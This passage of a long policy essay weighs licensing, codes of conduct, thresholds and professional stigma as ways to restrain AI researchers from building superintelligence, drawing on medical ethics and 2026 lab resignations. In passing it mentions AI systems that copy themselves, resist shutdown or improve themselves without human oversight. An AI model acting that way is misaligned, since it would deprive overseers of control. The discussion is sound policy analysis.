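Personal responsibility is also harder to assign in AI research than in medicine. Large teams build AI systems, and often no single member understands the whole. An AI board would find it hard to prove what one engineer had contributed to a harmful model, even if the company opened all its files. A doctor who injects a prisoner sees the result within minutes, whereas the harm from an AI system may happen far from the people who built it. Mittelstadt notes that people behave worse when they are distant from their victims.

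### The developer who refuses alone

In *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development*, Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai (2021) treat medicine as a model for AI to follow, while Mittelstadt mainly contrasts the two. They imagine developers who discover that their company's hiring software discriminates against minorities. Fixing this would make the software perform worse. The developers tell their managers, who don't care and threaten to replace them.

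They call this a social dilemma. Society would be best off if every developer refused such work, but each individual stands to lose so much by refusing that they carry on. A developer who refuses alone may lose the job, and the public gains nothing because the company hires someone else to finish the product. Companies face the same problem, because one that slows down to be careful may lose business to a less careful rival.

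Strümke and colleagues propose that every developer of medium- or high-risk AI should need a licence. A national organisation in each country would keep a register of developers and maintain a code of ethics, and a developer who broke the code could lose the licence. A manager who wanted unethical work done would then gain little from firing a developer who refused, because any qualified replacement would be bound by the same code. Strümke and colleagues compare this to medicine, where a doctor can point to a publicly known code when refusing.

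Strümke and colleagues are right about why a lone refusal achieves so little, but they are too optimistic about medicine. They think it highly unlikely that another member of a profession would agree to break its code. But American prisons have for decades found doctors willing to take part in executions, and the military turned to psychologists when psychiatrists refused to advise interrogators.

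Medicine's experience supports the case for a licence. The American Medical Association's code alone did not stop executions in North Carolina, but the medical board's threat to doctors' licences did for a while.

AI developers might also be harder to replace than doctors who take part in executions. A prison needs only one or two doctors for an execution, whereas a company needs many specialists to build a frontier model and would be in serious difficulty if it could recruit only a tenth of the qualified researchers. Developers would be easier to replace if companies could give the refusers' work to AI systems, which hold no licence that could be revoked.

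### Two proposals for a licence

Chinmayi Sharma (2025), a law professor at Fordham University, has made the most developed proposal. She would require engineers to hold a licence to build commercial AI products. They would complete some standardised training, prove their competence and follow binding technical and ethical standards. Panels of fellow professionals would hear complaints from colleagues and the public, and an engineer who fell below the minimum standard could lose the right to work.

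Sharma opens with the rush to build AI tools for hospitals during the Covid-19 pandemic. Developers produced hundreds within months, some in under four weeks. Researchers later reviewed the tools and found basic errors in how the developers had trained and tested them. They concluded that none was ready for real patients, though hospitals were already using some. Under Sharma's scheme, those errors would count as malpractice. An engineer whose employer wanted to sell such a tool could reply that they might lose their licence over it, which is a much better answer than a personal objection.

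In an interview published by Fordham University, Sharma responded to the worry that licensing would slow innovation by saying she would accept fewer products on the market so long as research stayed free. That seems sensible for hospital software, but it would leave a large gap if the aim was to stop superintelligence, because a company could build such a system and use it internally without selling it. A licence for that purpose would have to cover research, and most academics would resist that much more strongly than a licence for products.

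Before the 2024 UK election, the British Computer Society, now called BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, called for a public register of people in senior and high-stakes roles in AI and other important areas of technology, including the leaders of companies that run vital services. Candidates would have to pass an assessment of their competence and ethical values. ITPro's *'Unethical' tech leaders should be struck off like negligent doctors* quotes the society's president, Alistair Revell, as promising that "if they are found wanting, we will remove them".

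BCS cited the Post Office scandal, in which British courts convicted hundreds of branch managers on evidence from faulty accounting software. BCS said it would discipline any member shown by the inquiry to have broken its code. People who lose BCS's chartered status can still work in computing, so the register would matter only if the law or major employers required registration.

BCS's focus on leaders is practical because the person who approved a system is much easier to identify than everyone who wrote part of it. It also addresses one of Mittelstadt's worries, that professional ethics blames individual developers for their employers' decisions. But it would do less to help the junior engineer in the social dilemma, who would have no licence to cite when refusing.

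Neither proposal appears to have become law. David Evan Harris, a former research manager at Meta, mentioned Sharma's paper at a US Senate hearing in September 2024, and the idea still has supporters. Suskind (2025), a surgeon, called for an oath in the *Time* essay *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here's What It Should Say*. An oath would be far easier to introduce than a licence, but without a penalty it would add little to the promises that ACM and IEEE members already make.

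### The licence that software engineers didn't want

The United States has tried licensing software engineers. Texas became the first state to do so in 1998. The council of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) opposed the idea the next year, arguing that it was premature and would not make software more reliable. The national council that writes engineering examinations began offering one in software engineering in 2013. Only 81 people took it in its first five sittings, and the engineering council dropped it after April 2019.

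The main reason was probably that hardly anyone needed the licence. Many states require one only of engineers who offer their services to the public, and exempt those who work on their own employer's products, as most programmers do. A civil engineer needs a licence to approve the plans for a bridge, but no comparable rule stopped an unlicensed programmer from releasing software. Employers therefore had little reason to ask for a licence, and programmers had little reason to sit a difficult exam to get one.

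An AI law that copied the exemption for employees would exempt almost everyone who builds frontier models. To affect them, a law would have to prohibit companies from letting unlicensed people do the work.

In *Licensing AI Engineers*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2024) wrote that he could see the appeal of Sharma's proposal, but that such licensing "never seemed feasible", and he doubted that it had become so. Sharma answers people who think the industry would never accept licensing by saying that doctors once opposed it too. In her account, they changed their minds when patients began suing them in large numbers, because a recognised standard of practice gave them some protection. AI engineers might do the same after enough expensive lawsuits. But patients sued doctors personally, and people harmed by AI are more likely to sue the company, so the engineers may feel much less pressure.

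### Objections to an AI licence

A common objection is that AI is too new to have a settled standard of practice, so a board could not say what counts as malpractice. For this reason Bryan Choi, a legal scholar whose work Sharma discusses, doubts that courts should hold AI engineers to a professional standard. Sharma replies that some standards already exist, and that a profession can accept several schools of thought if each has scientific support. The Covid tools support Sharma's reply, because reviewers easily recognised the errors.

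The objection is weaker in one way against a ban on superintelligence, because a board can forbid something without knowing the right way to do it. But the board would need an explicit rule. Alper thought a general clause against departing from accepted practice was too weak to use against doctors who take part in executions. An AI company could answer a charge under such a clause by pointing out that its main competitors were all trying to build more capable systems.

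Sharma considers capture the most serious criticism. Professionals usually run their own licensing boards and can use them to keep out competitors and protect one another from discipline. Sharma suggests barring practising engineers from the board or giving half the seats to people from other fields. Strümke and colleagues also worry that large technology companies would "support" the bodies that write the codes in order to influence them.

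The psychologists' 2005 task force, most of whose members came from the military and the Defense Department, is a good reason to take concerns about a board's independence seriously. An AI board would face the same difficulty in finding independent experts, because a few companies employ most of the people who understand frontier models from the inside. Excluding current employees would help, although a former employee may still own shares in the company or hope to return to it.

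An American board controlled by engineers might also have trouble with competition law. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled against North Carolina's dental board, which had tried to stop non-dentists from whitening teeth. A state board run by active members of the trade it regulates can now face a competition lawsuit unless the state properly supervises it. An AI board that stopped some companies from building a product could expect a similar challenge. Closer state supervision would protect the board from such lawsuits but make it harder for the board to defy the state.

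Companies could also move the work abroad. A licence tied to products, like Sharma's, could partly prevent this, because a country can require licensed engineers for anything sold to its hospitals or banks, even if the company is based elsewhere. This works much less well for superintelligence, which might endanger everyone wherever it was built. Moving a frontier company would be slow and expensive, since it needs huge data centres and scarce staff, but a rival country with its own companies wouldn't need to attract foreign ones. A national licence could therefore slow the work in one country but leave the danger largely in place, unless other countries adopted similar rules.

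Medicine handles this problem rather poorly too, since each country still decides for itself whether to license a doctor accused of war crimes elsewhere.

Defining who practises AI engineering is also difficult. A frontier model depends on people who design its training, collect its data, write ordinary software and keep the computers running, and some of them already belong to other professions. Strümke and colleagues admit that this problem is serious, but reply that leaving it unsolved lets companies claim that their employees aren't AI developers. A workable compromise might be to license only those who direct the training of very large models or approve their use, much as one engineer signs the plans for a bridge that hundreds of people build. The people below them would have less protection if they refused work.

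The definition also determines what the board can punish. New York refused to investigate John Leso because it did not count his work at Guantanamo as psychology. If a law defined AI engineering as building products for customers, a board could decide that it had no authority over secret military research or systems that a company used only internally.

### What a government would let an AI board forbid

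Even if a country solved these problems and created an AI board with power over licences, the board would still get that power from the legislature. North Carolina's medical board did too, and the courts stopped it from punishing doctors for helping with executions. If an AI board declared it misconduct to train a superintelligent system while the government was paying companies to try to train one, the companies would sue and have a good chance of winning.

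An AI board might have a slightly better legal case than the medical board had, because North Carolina law required a doctor at every execution and no law requires anyone to build superintelligence. But a legislature could quickly remove that advantage with a safe-harbour law, as Illinois did for execution doctors, and Congress could override a state board. Governments expect AI to bring economic growth and military strength, so they have much stronger reasons to protect it than they had to protect execution doctors.

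The board might still cause a useful delay, as North Carolina's medical board did for about two years before it lost in court. Two years is a long time in AI, and opponents of superintelligence could use it to seek a law or a treaty. The delay would help them only if engineers took the board's threat as seriously as North Carolina's prison doctors did. Companies could weaken that threat by promising to pay their staff's legal costs until the courts ruled.

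A licence could even make dangerous AI research look more respectable. Medical boards don't license anyone to execute prisoners, but an AI board would license people to build AI, so a company could cite its licensed staff as evidence that its most dangerous project was being handled responsibly. States have similarly cited the presence of doctors when defending lethal injection in court.

The board would have more freedom over work the government did not want to protect. It could discipline an engineer who sold hospitals a badly tested diagnostic tool, because no legislature wants such tools sold. Sharma also imagines engineers refusing as a profession to build chatbots for children or facial recognition for the police. They might well succeed with the chatbots, but refusing the police could meet the same resistance as the medical board's policy on executions, because the customer would be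 part of the government.

A licence would be most useful against superintelligence if a government had already banned its development. The British tribunal that struck off Derek Keilloh could punish him without challenging the state, which had already condemned the abuse. Under a ban, an AI board could similarly add to the legal penalties by taking away an engineer's licence. A rich company might treat a fine as a business expense, but its engineers could not so easily accept the end of their careers. The threat would also help an engineer whose employer was secretly breaking the ban. The engineer could refuse to take part, report the project, and expect any licensed replacement to have the same reason to refuse.

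## What exactly would an AI rule forbid?

A ban on building superintelligence would have to define which acts count as taking part, and from what point. This is harder than it is for executions, where a doctor who starts the intravenous line knows what it is for and the result is soon visible. A researcher who helps to train a large AI model often can't predict what it will be able to do, and there will be no obvious point at which a company starts building superintelligence. Researchers also disagree about how dangerous superintelligence would be.

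A professional rule would need its own definition of "superintelligence", because a US presidential order now applies the term to AI in general. In September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order gives the new term the meaning that a federal statute gives the old one. That meaning covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals people have set, including software that suggests films. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the order also gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition.

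### A draft on the AMA's pattern

The draft below is only an illustration. It copies the three categories in the American Medical Association's rule on executions: causing the death directly, adding to someone else's ability to cause it, and automatically causing the execution to go ahead.

> An AI researcher must not take part in building superintelligence, meaning an AI system that would outperform humans at nearly all intellectual work. Taking part means any act that would:
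>
> (a) directly create such a system;
>
> (b) assist or supervise another person in creating one, or contribute to that person's ability to do so; or
>
> (c) automatically cause one to be created.

Training the largest models looks like the clearest case of directly creating the system, but the engineers whose training run first produces superintelligence may not know beforehand that it will. A rule that covers only people who know may apply to nobody until it is too late, while covering everyone whose run might succeed could ban most work on frontier AI, which is a much larger demand. Doctors asked to take part in an execution know what they are being asked to do, because the execution has a warrant and a date.

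Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training, in which a model attempts tasks such as writing code and the training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The engineers who design this stage can add a great deal to a model's ability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at predicting unseen text after the first stage of training. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. The draft should therefore treat designing this stage as directly creating the system rather than assisting. An engineer who sets a model to train its own successor, with nobody approving the steps, would also fall under (c).

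Chip designers contribute to other people's ability to build superintelligence, so a literal reading of (b) forbids their job. Such a ban is hard to defend, since the same chips can run hospital software and weather forecasts, and the designer may not know what a buyer will do with them. Most chip designers aren't AI researchers, so a professional rule could leave them out, just as the AMA's rule leaves out drug makers. That might be a serious omission, because only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and their refusal could have as much effect as the drug makers' did.

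People who run data centres are a closer case, because the AMA forbids doctors to maintain lethal injection devices. An engineer who keeps thousands of chips working through a particular training run knows what the run is for, and would count as assisting. But the engineer might spend the next week using the same machines to keep a chatbot online, so the rule would have to forbid work on the run but allow the rest of the job. It presumably wouldn't apply to the electrician who services the building.

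### Why testing and alignment research are contested

Companies test their models for dangerous abilities. In one kind of test, described by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, novices attempt simulated steps of a biological attack, and testers measure how much a model helps them. Running such a test could easily count as taking part under a rule modeled on the AMA's, which forbids both testing the injection device and giving technical advice. A company can use the results to fix a model and then release it, much as an execution team can use a heartbeat check to decide to give more of the drug. But a company can also hold a model back because of a bad result, and without tests nobody would know when to object.

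The AMA lets psychiatrists report a prisoner's diagnosis but not rule on competence. An AI rule could likewise let testers report what a model can do but leave the decision whether to continue to somebody else. This seems the best place to draw the line, although a company in a hurry may treat "we found nothing alarming" as approval whatever the tester intended.

Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, resembles treating a condemned prisoner's psychosis, which does good but also allows the execution to go ahead. A company that can't get a powerful model to follow instructions has a good reason not to release it, and successful alignment research removes that reason. Something like this has already happened. Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, and OpenAI used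 it to turn a raw text predictor into ChatGPT.

Alignment researchers can reply that companies will build the systems anyway, and that an aligned one is less dangerous. This is the harm-reduction argument again, and it depends on the same three conditions as it does for execution doctors. Unlike those doctors, alignment researchers can also point out that if a ban is to last until scientists know how to build superintelligence safely, someone has to do the research to find out how. An exemption for alignment therefore seems necessary, even though companies would be tempted to relabel other work as alignment.

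Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, tried to draw this boundary for a different purpose, which was to limit the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities work than miss harmful work. Their definition exempts "narrow safety activities", but they would consider dropping the exemption if it proved too hard to judge which activities qualify. They also think it unimportant how the definition classifies work that uses little computing power.

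Not all of this would work in a rule for individuals. Small-scale work matters because an idea about training may need very little computing power until someone else uses it in a giant run. An overly broad definition could also do more harm to a researcher, who might lose a career, than to a company, which would lose some computing time.

The AMA also says that nobody should force doctors to help establish a prisoner's competence to be executed, or to treat an incompetent condemned prisoner, against their personal beliefs. It says doctors who object should be able to transfer the prisoner's care to a colleague. A similar rule for AI could let researchers refuse testing or alignment work without condemning the people who do it, and employers might accept such a rule more readily than a ban.

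### When would the rule start to apply?

Researchers would also need a way to tell when ordinary work becomes forbidden. A limit on training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, is attractive because engineers can calculate that number before training begins. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses a threshold of 10^26 operations.

A threshold of 10^26 operations is already a poor guide to a model's capabilities. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had used less compute than that to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. He explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have contributed more to recent progress than additional computing power has. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of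 how quickly the compute needed for a given level of performance halves, ranging from six to eight months. Even at the slowest rate, performance that takes 10^26 operations to reach today would take about an eighth of that in two years. Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, but it would then start to catch smaller companies and perhaps universities.

Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Restricting a company's total supply of compute could therefore slow the company down, even though people can tell less and less about a model from the size of a single training run.

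In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. Developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Unlike a compute threshold, this limit would account for gains from better algorithms. Developers could also reach it quickly. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025.

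However, loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss barely differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Companies could also cheat by making a model's score worse without making it less capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that a model that never produced the letter Z would have an infinitely bad score and could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick, but perhaps not a subtler one. Larsen and his co-authors still support the limit as one measure among several, but they worry that existing models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite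 the limit.

A rule could instead depend on what a model can do. Some developers' safety frameworks already list abilities, such as helping people with basic technical training make biological weapons, that would make a model too risky without adequate safeguards. Abilities are closer to what people fear than a count of operations is. But a company can measure a model's abilities only once the model exists, so engineers could finish it before learning that they had broken the rule. The rule could avoid this by forbidding work on any stronger model once the current one passes a set threshold.

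The tests are also becoming less reliable. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that abilities useful for AI research are rising quickly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

Another possible trigger is the automation of AI research. The fear is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of this research AI does. Anthropic estimates, using ratings from its models, that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. People supervised that work, and it is hard to say what percentage a rule should forbid.

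Removing the supervision is easier to forbid because it is a person's specific act. An engineer knows whether they have allowed an AI system to start training its successor without asking anyone.

The rule could also forbid all work on more capable systems until the developer had an accepted safety argument, meaning a case, backed by evidence, that the system would be safe. This suits a disputed danger because the developer has to persuade the doubters. But the rule's effect depends heavily on who must accept the argument. Larsen and his co-authors think a promise to write "a viable safety case" is easier to game than a limit on loss, which is at least a number. The psychologists' 2005 task force shows how badly a review can go when most of the judges come from the organisations that want the work to proceed.

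Governments could combine several of these triggers and hire auditors to check them. An individual researcher can't audit an employer, so a professional rule probably works best if it forbids unsupervised self-improvement. The drawback is that this rule would permit most of what frontier companies do now, including training the largest models.

### What existing texts ask of a researcher

The best-known call for a ban is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that this can be done safely and under control and the public strongly supports it. According to the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, more than 50,000 people soon signed it, including five Nobel laureates and the two most cited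 scientists of all time.

Signing commits a researcher to very little. The text doesn't specify who should impose the prohibition, and it contains no request to refuse a job. Someone could sign it and keep training frontier models without being a hypocrite, because they can reasonably want a law that binds every company while doubting that their own resignation would help. The AMA, by contrast, restricts what doctors do at work but not their politics.

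*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026), whose endorsers include the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, asks for the same prohibition and adds more practical ones. The text that the campaign Stop the Race to Replace Humans publishes bars anyone from designing AI systems that can copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. An engineer could check a design against most of that list. But the campaign addresses its demands to governments and companies, so it too does not tell employees to refuse.

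Oaths do apply to individuals, but they mostly concern attitudes. In 2018 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni published a Hippocratic oath for AI practitioners, adapted from a modern version of the doctors' oath. Practitioners who swear it promise to respect privacy, consider fairness, take care in matters of life and death, and not "play at God" or let their technology do so. A researcher who expected superintelligence to cure cancer could sincerely swear this oath and go on building it, even though the last promise might sound like a ban.

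*Do scientists need an AI Hippocratic oath?* (D'Agostino, 2022) reports that researchers and technologists were divided over a Hippocratic oath for AI scientists. Nikolas Siafakas, a doctor in a computer science department, wanted one universal oath so that AI scientists would share the same values. John Nosta, a member of Google Health's advisory board, thought an oath was more of a "feel good" tactic than a solution. The computer scientist Daniel Roy thought the analogy with medicine was too weak to guide AI research. *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic 'Oath' for Developers* (Gosier, 2026) reports a Fordham law professor's argument that a code would help developers resist pressure for profit. Such a code would help most if it named the acts developers could refuse.

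### Could researchers agree without agreeing about extinction?

The AMA could stay neutral on the death penalty because its rule rested on the doctor's role as a healer, which killing a prisoner plainly contradicts. Building superintelligence doesn't contradict the AI researcher's role in the same way. The scientists who founded the field in the 1950s wanted machines that could simulate every feature of intelligence, so a researcher who builds a superintelligent one has arguably succeeded at the job. Anyone who calls this a betrayal of the profession has to argue that the machine would be harmful, which researchers dispute.

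A different account of the role might work better. Boddington (2017), in *Codes of Professional Ethics*, argues that such codes are needed because professionals have skills and knowledge that the public lacks, which leaves the public vulnerable. This applies well to frontier AI, since outsiders can't easily tell what an unreleased model can do or whether its operators could stop it. That vulnerability could justify a duty for researchers not to give a system more freedom than people can supervise, and a duty not to hide what they learn about it. Even researchers who dismiss the risk of extinction could accept both.

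Survey evidence suggests that a rule of this kind would be easier to pass than a ban. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Depending on the question's wording, 38 to 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. Yet 68 percent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better, but they broadly agreed that research on reducing the risks deserved higher priority.

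The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked a more direct question in a survey of 475 people, mostly academics, that it published in 2025. About 70 percent opposed halting research on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks) until there was a way to fully control it. Both surveys predate the advances of 2026, so opinion may have shifted, and people who answer a survey about AI risk may not be typical. But on those figures, if an association asked its members to vote on banning superintelligence, the ban could easily fail.

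Unsupervised self-improvement has more opponents, including some people who run frontier research. Kaplan wrote that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". According to Giella, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, finds it hard to imagine humanity keeping control if such improvement is fully unconstrained. Brakel (2026), writing for the Future of Life Institute in *We must pressure AI companies*, wanted immediate limits on recursive self-improvement.

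They may agree only because nobody has defined "oversight". An engineer who skims a summary of what a thousand AI agents did overnight could sincerely call that oversight, so the rule would need to list specific acts, as the AMA's did. An AI list might forbid letting a model start a large training run without a named person's approval, disabling the means of stopping it, and withholding test results from whoever has to decide.

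## Could stigma restrain AI researchers without a licence?

Researchers could enforce some rules on one another without a law or a licensing board. They could refuse to hire, work with, invite or honour colleagues who broke the rules, or keep them out of learned societies. Such pressure has changed a few decisions about military AI, but there is little sign that it has made frontier AI companies harder to staff. Refusal to take part could still achieve more in AI than in medicine, because frontier companies need so many specialists.

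### Penalties that need no law

Gene editing shows how harsh these penalties can be. Stanford HAI's *Rob Reich* (2022), an interview with a political philosopher, describes how biomedical researchers agreed not to edit human eggs, sperm or embryos. The researcher He Jiankui edited embryos anyway, and in 2018 he announced the birth of gene-edited twins in China. Other scientists disinvited him from every professional meeting, and no journal would publish his work. A Chinese court also sent him to prison, so it is hard to say how much the shunning would have achieved alone.

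Reich said that almost no one could name an AI scientist whom colleagues had cast out in this way. He thought that even someone who built a model to predict crimes from people's faces would lose no professional opportunities. That was slightly too pessimistic. In June 2020 more than 1,000 researchers signed a letter against a forthcoming paper that claimed to do almost exactly this, and the publisher, Springer Nature, replied that it had rejected the paper. But the signatories opposed only the paper's publication and did not ask anyone to shun the researchers.

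Universities and other technology companies could refuse to hire people who had worked on a forbidden project. This would not worry researchers who meant to stay, since the companies doing the work are among the best-paying employers in the field. It would mainly hurt those who wanted to leave and needed another job. Unless the refusal exempted people who quit, it would help the companies keep their staff.

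Academics could refuse to write papers with a company's researchers or to recommend students for its internships. Many would lose access to computing power and models that universities can't afford. Professors who refused to recommend students to the best-known companies might also soon attract fewer students.

The organisers of the main machine-learning conferences could turn away a company's papers, speakers and sponsorship. These conferences are the nearest equivalent to the meetings He Jiankui was shut out of. But AI companies already keep many of their most valuable methods secret, so they would probably miss recruiting at the conferences more than publishing there.

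Prize committees and learned societies could withhold honours, but they have shown little interest in doing so. In 2025 Britain's Royal Society decided not to discipline Elon Musk, a fellow, although more than 3,000 scientists had signed a letter objecting to his public conduct. Most of the complaints were unrelated to xAI, the frontier AI company he ran. A society reluctant to act in that case would probably be more reluctant to expel someone for the research that had earned the fellowship.

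An association that organised a boycott could also break competition law. The AMA once considered it unethical for doctors to associate professionally with chiropractors. In *Wilk v. American Medical Association*, a federal judge ruled in 1987 that this was an illegal boycott, and an appeals court agreed in 1990. An AI company could make a similar claim against an association that told its members to shun the company's staff. Researchers who each decided for themselves whom to work with would face much less legal risk.

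AI researchers are easier to stigmatise than doctors who take part in American executions, because secrecy laws hide the doctors' names. AI researchers publish papers under their own names and list their jobs online. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 listed contributors by the part of the work they did.

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics. More than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and 72 percent wanted safety research to have higher priority. This worry may not lead to stigma, because people can fear a technology without disapproving of those who build it, and some of the most worried researchers are building it themselves.

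### What staff and academics have tried

The best-known refusal in AI was at Google. The company was helping the US Defense Department with Project Maven, which used AI to pick out people and objects in drone footage. In the spring of 2018, about 4,000 employees, less than 5 percent of the workforce, signed a letter asking Google to leave "the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. In June, Google said it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

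After Google left Maven, other companies took over the work, most prominently Palantir. By 2025 the Pentagon had raised the limit on Palantir's Maven contract to about $1.3 billion. Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons in February of that year. The protest kept Google out of Maven for a while, but the project continued, much as the psychiatrists' ban left psychologists to advise the interrogators at Guantanamo.

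Academics got a quicker result at KAIST, a leading South Korean university that had opened a military AI centre with the arms company Hanwha Systems. In April 2018 more than 50 AI researchers from about 30 countries said they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or collaborate with it until it promised not to develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. Its president made that promise, and the researchers ended the boycott within a week.

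The boycott of KAIST is the clearest case of academics using refusal to collaborate as a penalty in AI, and they gave up almost nothing by taking part. KAIST may not have lost much either, since it said it had never intended to build autonomous weapons and it kept the research centre that had prompted the boycott.

In July 2018 the Future of Life Institute published a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons. Its signatories promise not to take part in developing, making, trading or using them. The *Statement on Superintelligence* contains no such personal commitment. According to D'Agostino, 274 organisations and 3,806 individuals had signed the pledge by June 2022. Nobody penalises a signatory who breaks the promise. Companies such as Anduril and Helsing sell AI to armed forces and can recruit engineers who don't object, so the pledge may have affected who does the work more than how much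 gets done.

Google's employees also objected to the members of an AI ethics board the company set up in 2019. One member ran a drone company that used AI for military purposes. D’Agostino reports that Google cancelled the board after less than two weeks.

Staff had less success in 2026. In February the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop its limits on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and more than 300 Google employees and 60 OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking their companies to keep the same limits. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon almost immediately. OpenAI said its contract contained similar limits, so the signatories may have got part of what they wanted. In April about 600 Google employees asked the company to refuse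 classified military work, but Google went ahead with it.

Jacobin's *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026) argues that technology workers have lost much of the power they had a few years ago, especially because of AI. Refusing military work had also become riskier for companies. Maven was a small contract for Google in 2018, and dropping it did not put the company at odds with the president. By 2026, a company that refused the Pentagon could expect the government to punish it and a competitor to replace it.

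The protesters who succeeded asked for something narrow that the institution could easily grant. KAIST could promise not to build weapons it said it wasn't building, and Google could give up Maven without changing its main business. Frontier AI is the main business of OpenAI and Anthropic, so a demand to stop building it would meet far more resistance.

### The resignations of autumn 2026

On 9 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years working on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure of the race, though he did not call it fake. He also thought that researchers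 who saw the danger carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

Coxon's refusal was expensive. Antonin (2026), a software engineer, points out in the blog post *Good people refuse to do bad things* that Coxon left two months before he would have fully owned his first shares in the company. A doctor who declines to help with an execution loses a fee but keeps the rest of the practice, whereas the objectionable work may be a frontier researcher's whole job.

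Coxon's announcement drew more than 115 million views. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk surged in the following days, helped by calls for a slowdown from the heads of frontier companies. Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, but this time important staff who were still at Anthropic publicly agreed (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

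One of them was Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company. He wrote that Coxon was correct, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, but he stayed at the company. A stigma depends on people concluding that the work is dangerous and that a decent person would therefore not do it. Hubinger publicly accepts the danger but not that conclusion.

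About two weeks before Coxon resigned, Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton describes former colleagues who are terrified of what they are building but fear that less conscientious people would replace them if they left. Benton expects little restraint while outsiders cannot see what the companies are doing, and wanted to help show that independent checks are possible.

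David Robinson criticised how OpenAI works. He had spent three and a half years there and led the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He argued in *The Atlantic* that finding problems by trial and error "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its safety measures.

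On 8 October the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), an open letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He admits that he once avoided thinking about the harm his research might do because he wanted to keep doing work he loved. He argues that safety teams are not slowing the race enough, and rejects the claim that each company or country must win it before a worse one does.

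Bengio also offers an alternative to researchers who leave their jobs. He founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that aims to build AI that is safe by design, and he says Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. The World Medical Association can't give as much practical help to a doctor who loses a job for refusing. But Bengio also has an interest in whether researchers leave, since LawZero needs to recruit them.

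The letter is still much gentler than a medical ban such as the AMA's, which passes judgement on doctors who take part in executions. Bengio writes that he does not mean to judge those who stay, and concedes that they have "real reasons to continue", including better access to information and resources. Younger researchers are unlikely to shun the companies' employees if the field's most prominent critic of those companies won't condemn them.

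### Would careful people do more good inside?

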